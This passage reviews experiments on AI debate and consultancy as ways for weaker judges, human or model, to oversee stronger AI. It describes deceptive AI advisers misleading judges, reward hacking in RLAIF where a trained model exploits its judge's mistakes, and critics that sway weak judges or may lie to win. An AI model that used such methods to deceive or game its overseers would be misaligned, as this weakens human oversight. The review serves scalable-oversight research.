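In all of these experiments, people heard only one side at a time. If arguments for and against an answer simply added up, the quiz results could predict what people would do after hearing both. Truthful arguments by Claude changed the odds of a right answer from 2.36 to 4.68, and deceptive ones changed them to 1.23. Applying both changes gives

$$2.36 \times \frac{4.68}{2.36} \times \frac{1.23}{2.36} \approx 2.44,$$

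or an accuracy of about 71%. That is 16 points better than with a lying AI and 11 points worse than with a truthful one, but almost the same as working alone. Without the forecasts, the prediction is about 85%, compared with 80% alone.

An opponent therefore protects the judge from lies by cancelling persuasion in general, even when the adviser is right. By these figures, a single adviser would do better than a debate if it argued for the right answer more than about 58% of the time, or 75% without the forecasts. Si and colleagues' results for opposing explanations implied a similar threshold of about 60%. But people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually truthful, which would lower the threshold.

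The results for one-sided persuasion apply well to consultancy, which is itself one-sided. They apply less well to debate, where an opponent can expose a false claim or supply missing context. The debates on COVID-19 produced gains of about seven points and those on little-known technologies about ten, both somewhat more than this arithmetic predicts. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

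The conspiracy experiments give some idea of how well a reply can correct false arguments. After an AI had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But among people who had heard only the case against their theory, belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level. Some effect of being misled may therefore remain after a correction, although the second AI may also have argued less effectively because it concentrated on particular claims.

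These corrections had advantages that an opponent in a debate would lack. The notice came from the researchers, and the misleading AI could not respond to it. In a debate, each side can accuse the other of lying, and the judge has to work out which accusation is true. A debater limited to 100 words also cannot rebut six or seven false claims, so several claims in a very dense case could go unanswered. Most debate experiments limit the length of both sides' speeches, which prevents one side from overwhelming the other with claims but also limits how much an opponent can explain.

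Presentation can still influence verdicts when an opponent replies. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind the quizzes), presentation alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers kept only versions that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training could also select for whatever influences judges, much as the researchers did.

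Speaking order seemed to matter even more. The 369 judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier. About half of the judges saw each order, so overall they were right only about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy may have been low partly because the debaters defending a false answer accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious.

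If speaking order affects verdicts, developers could randomise it so that it doesn't favour either side on average. That might be enough for training, but an overseer's verdict on a single question would still depend partly on who spoke first. Two judges could read the same debate in opposite orders, and a disagreement between them would at least be a warning that the order may have affected the verdict.

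Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other considerations, such as motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This correlation doesn't establish that attention to physical evidence made judges more accurate. Some stories may have been easier because their physical evidence was clearer, or more careful readers may have been more likely both to mention the evidence and to be right. Researchers could test whether attention to evidence improves verdicts by asking a random half of the judges to list the physical evidence on each side before deciding.

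## Experiments in which AI models stand in for human judges

Testing an idea with human judges means recruiting and paying hundreds of people, so many researchers use AI models first. Usually a weaker model judges a debate between copies of a stronger one, which imitates the gap in ability between a person and a very capable AI.

Models are much cheaper judges than people, so experiments can collect many more verdicts from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people gave 507 verdicts and models gave more than 75,000. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated about 50,000 versions of a debate for each of its questions, and a model judged them all for about $3 per question. A person who took one minute for each version would have needed more than 800 hours per question.

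Training an AI through debate also requires a large number of verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about research at Google DeepMind, point out that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), too many for people to judge quickly enough. They expect today's AI systems to rate the next generation's work, while people design the rules of the debates and audit the results. The model would then be the overseer rather than a stand-in for one, so its weaknesses would matter even if people don't share them.

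### Does debate beat answering alone?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran about five million model calls on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models, most of them weaker, acted as judges. For three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

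Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the consultant was wrong half the time by design, so the researchers also had each judge answer without help. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest judge less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse after watching copies of itself debate than it did alone.

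Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is practice. Developers train models to answer questions, and seldom to judge debates.

The researchers also tested an AI that argues for the answer it prefers, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges who heard a single adviser were about as convinced when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones. On the questions with hidden articles, the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, so each point of accuracy lost on right answers had to be offset by a gain of more than seven points on wrong ones. The gain was smaller than that, so the single adviser led to more accurate verdicts overall.

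The researchers then read 12 debates on logic problems in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky and colleagues studied when a judge does benefit from an objection. One copy of a stronger model solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. All three had the whole problem. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

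The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and the researchers added mathematics in June. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. If an AI is right 61% of the time, a judge that accepts all its solutions has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
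|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
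| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 and by 8 to 11 points of accuracy. In the next two rows, debate made no detectable difference. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge got a simpler prompt for the programming problems, its gain from debate halved to about 7 points, because the judge did better in consultancy.

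In the maths results, too, whether debate appeared to help depended on the comparison. All three judges did worse when the AI defended its solution than when they saw the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that consultancy produced much more false agreement among the less capable models. Hearing only one side made these judges more likely to agree and less accurate, much as one-sided advice did with people.

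Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. On the code and logic tasks where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of judges' verdicts unchanged. The first message also improved discrimination, the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the programming problems, seeing the critique lowered the Qwen3.5-35B judge's acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for wrong solutions and raised it by 2 points for right ones. For gpt-oss-20B, however, discrimination fell by about 4 points.

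The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the critics that made no difference, so that strength alone was not enough. On the programming problems, two critics had little or no advantage over their judges. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at checking than its judge was when shown only the solution, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

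The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. On the programming problems, this raised the score after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81 and cut debate's advantage from 0.14 to 0.03. The score after debate stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84, which suggests that the critic's ability had been limiting it.

### Checking the critique or taking the critic's word

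A judge given a critique can either work through the problem to check the objection or summarise what each side said and decide whom to believe.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of the first from a task about trees, which in computing are branching networks of points. The program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given sum of subtree sizes. For *n* points, the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program ruled out only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found no problem and accepted the program. In the version with a critic, the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case on which the program failed. The judge then worked out the minimum itself, saw that three points cannot give a sum of 3 because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

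In another example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge confidently rejected the objection after writing out a table of checks in which the row for zero relied on a special case that the program did not contain. A judge can therefore write what looks like verification without checking the program.

The researchers reviewed transcripts and reported how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the three pairings that benefited from debate on code and logic, the judge had done this for 91% to 100% of its correct verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B on the programming problems, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and to 16% when it saw only the critic's first message. Having a critic seems to have made this judge check less of the work itself.

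But these rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges checked when the critic misled them. Other results suggest they often didn't check, or that their checks failed. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The questions critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the gap. Still, in the pairings where debate helped, judges' scores ended within 3 points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

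If so, the overseer could skip the debate and simply defer to the critic instead of the first AI. This works in this set-up because the critic is free to agree, so its verdict is informative even to a judge that ignores its reasons. Julian Michael objected on these grounds that the format is a grader with extra steps, not an adversarial debate. In a debate with assigned sides, a debater objects to every answer, so the judge can't decide based only on whether someone objects.

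Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues answered by recalculating their results with Youden's *J*, which equals the discrimination gap and is zero for any judge who guesses. The five pairings that had shown significant gains still did.

### Training an AI with debates

A critic that is rewarded for winning has less reason to agree. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the August paper on the Google DeepMind research, examines the effect of rewarding a critic this way. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model instead of a person rates the responses used in training. RLAIF is prone to reward hacking, in which the AI being trained learns to exploit the rater's mistakes, so its ratings rise while its work does not improve.

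The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the model in training could at first, but that model soon overtook it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

One experiment compared three formats. With one turn, the AI wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. With two turns, another copy of the AI criticised the solution before the judge decided. With three turns, the first AI could also reply to the criticism. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solution, the AI that wrote it scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25. The same model learned both roles, though only the first turn matters after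 training.

The measure of the judge's reliability was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It is a rescaled version of discrimination. If *a* is the share of solutions that are right, *p* the share the judge accepts, and *h* and *f* the shares of right and wrong solutions it accepts, then

$$\text{MCC} = (h-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

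With one turn and no critic, the judge became steadily less reliable during training. Its ratings kept rising, but the AI's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the AI's accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for an AI trained on the true answers.

The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues care more about how long accuracy lasted. Developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't reduce accuracy if training continues too long. Arcadia Alignment found something similar without any training, by generating many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest.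 On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge saw only the solution, and adding a critic prevented this. Making the critic better at winning had no clear effect.

### Why a reply helped a weaker judge

With the normal judge, the third turn added nothing, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals hardly matter. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems alone. With this judge, each additional turn, up to three, improved both the judge's reliability and the trained AI's accuracy. Training with the weakened judge and three turns produced an AI nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and two turns.

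A judge that can't do the mathematics can't test a criticism itself, so it has to rely on what the debaters tell it. In the two-turn format, the critic speaks last, and it easily swayed the weakened judge. A reply lets the other side answer a false objection, and the transcripts suggest that it also drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Elasky and colleagues' critics were not rewarded for winning, so their judges faced fewer false objections. Rebuttals may therefore matter most when the critic is trying to win and the judge can't check its criticisms.

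This would make rebuttals more useful to people judging questions beyond their expertise than to most of the model judges in these studies, but there is still little evidence for it. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a reply improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

Judges remained exploitable throughout. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every debate and the training failed. They expect the same problem in other debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

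Even an honest critic may struggle to persuade the judge. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

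A critic that is useful in training can still be a bad guide for a person who has to decide whether to believe its objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side, and say that it may even lie as long as the training produces correct and well-behaved solutions. In the training runs, the critic often conceded early on but rarely later, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions.

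### What carries over to people

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* gives the closest comparison between human and AI judges, since both judged debates about the same kind of stories.

| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The formats ranked in the same order for AI and human judges. But debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points for the AI judge and 10 for people, mostly because a single adviser improved the AI judge's accuracy so little. An estimate of the benefit to people based on the AI judge's results would have been more than twice the actual figure.

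Even the direction of the effect can differ between people and model judges. In the debates on little-known technologies, people became more accurate while most model judges did not. Rahman and colleagues' model judges resembled people more closely, improving with a truthful consultant and doing much worse with a misleading one. Models also differ from one another. In the 2024 study, debate helped GPT-3.5 but harmed a weaker judge on the same questions. A result with one model is therefore weak evidence about other models, and even weaker evidence about people.

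Large models can already answer many questions that most people have to guess at. A model's ten-thousandth verdict is also as careful as its first, while a person may skim, get bored or give up. Experiments with models will therefore tend to miss the problems that people have with formats that demand a lot of reading.

Models have biases too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that an answer's position and length still biased stronger models, though less than weaker ones. Researchers can partly cancel the effect of position by having a model judge each debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time. This works less well with human judges, who may remember the debate from their first reading.

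Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested whether arguments that persuade people also persuade models. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that change their mind. Eight models read 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and judged each reply as if they had written the original post. The models agreed with the real authors only 54% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Replies that brought in new material tended to persuade people, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

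People also differ in what persuades them, so another person might not have matched the authors well either. The study is about persuasion, not truth. But it suggests that an AI trained to convince a model judge will learn somewhat different habits from one trained to convince people, and that a panel of several models is a poor substitute for a group of people.

Confidence is the least comparable measure between model and human judges. Arcadia Alignment took it from the probability a model gave to a one-word verdict, and Kenton and colleagues used the share of eight votes. Neither corresponds to what people do when they rate how sure they feel. A model that votes the same way eight times is consistent, but it can still be wrong. Studies with model judges therefore provide very little evidence about whether debate makes people overconfident.

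Experiments with AI judges are more useful for finding conditions to test with people. A critic that knows no more than the judge probably wouldn't help a human judge either. It is less clear whether people check critiques or take the critic's word, because all of Elasky and colleagues' judges came from the same family of models as their critics. Related models may understand each other's reasoning unusually well, or share blind spots. An experiment could show some people only the critic's verdict and others the verdict with its reasons, and make the critic wrong in a known share of cases. If the reasons didn't help people reject the wrong verdicts, people would be taking the critic's word too.
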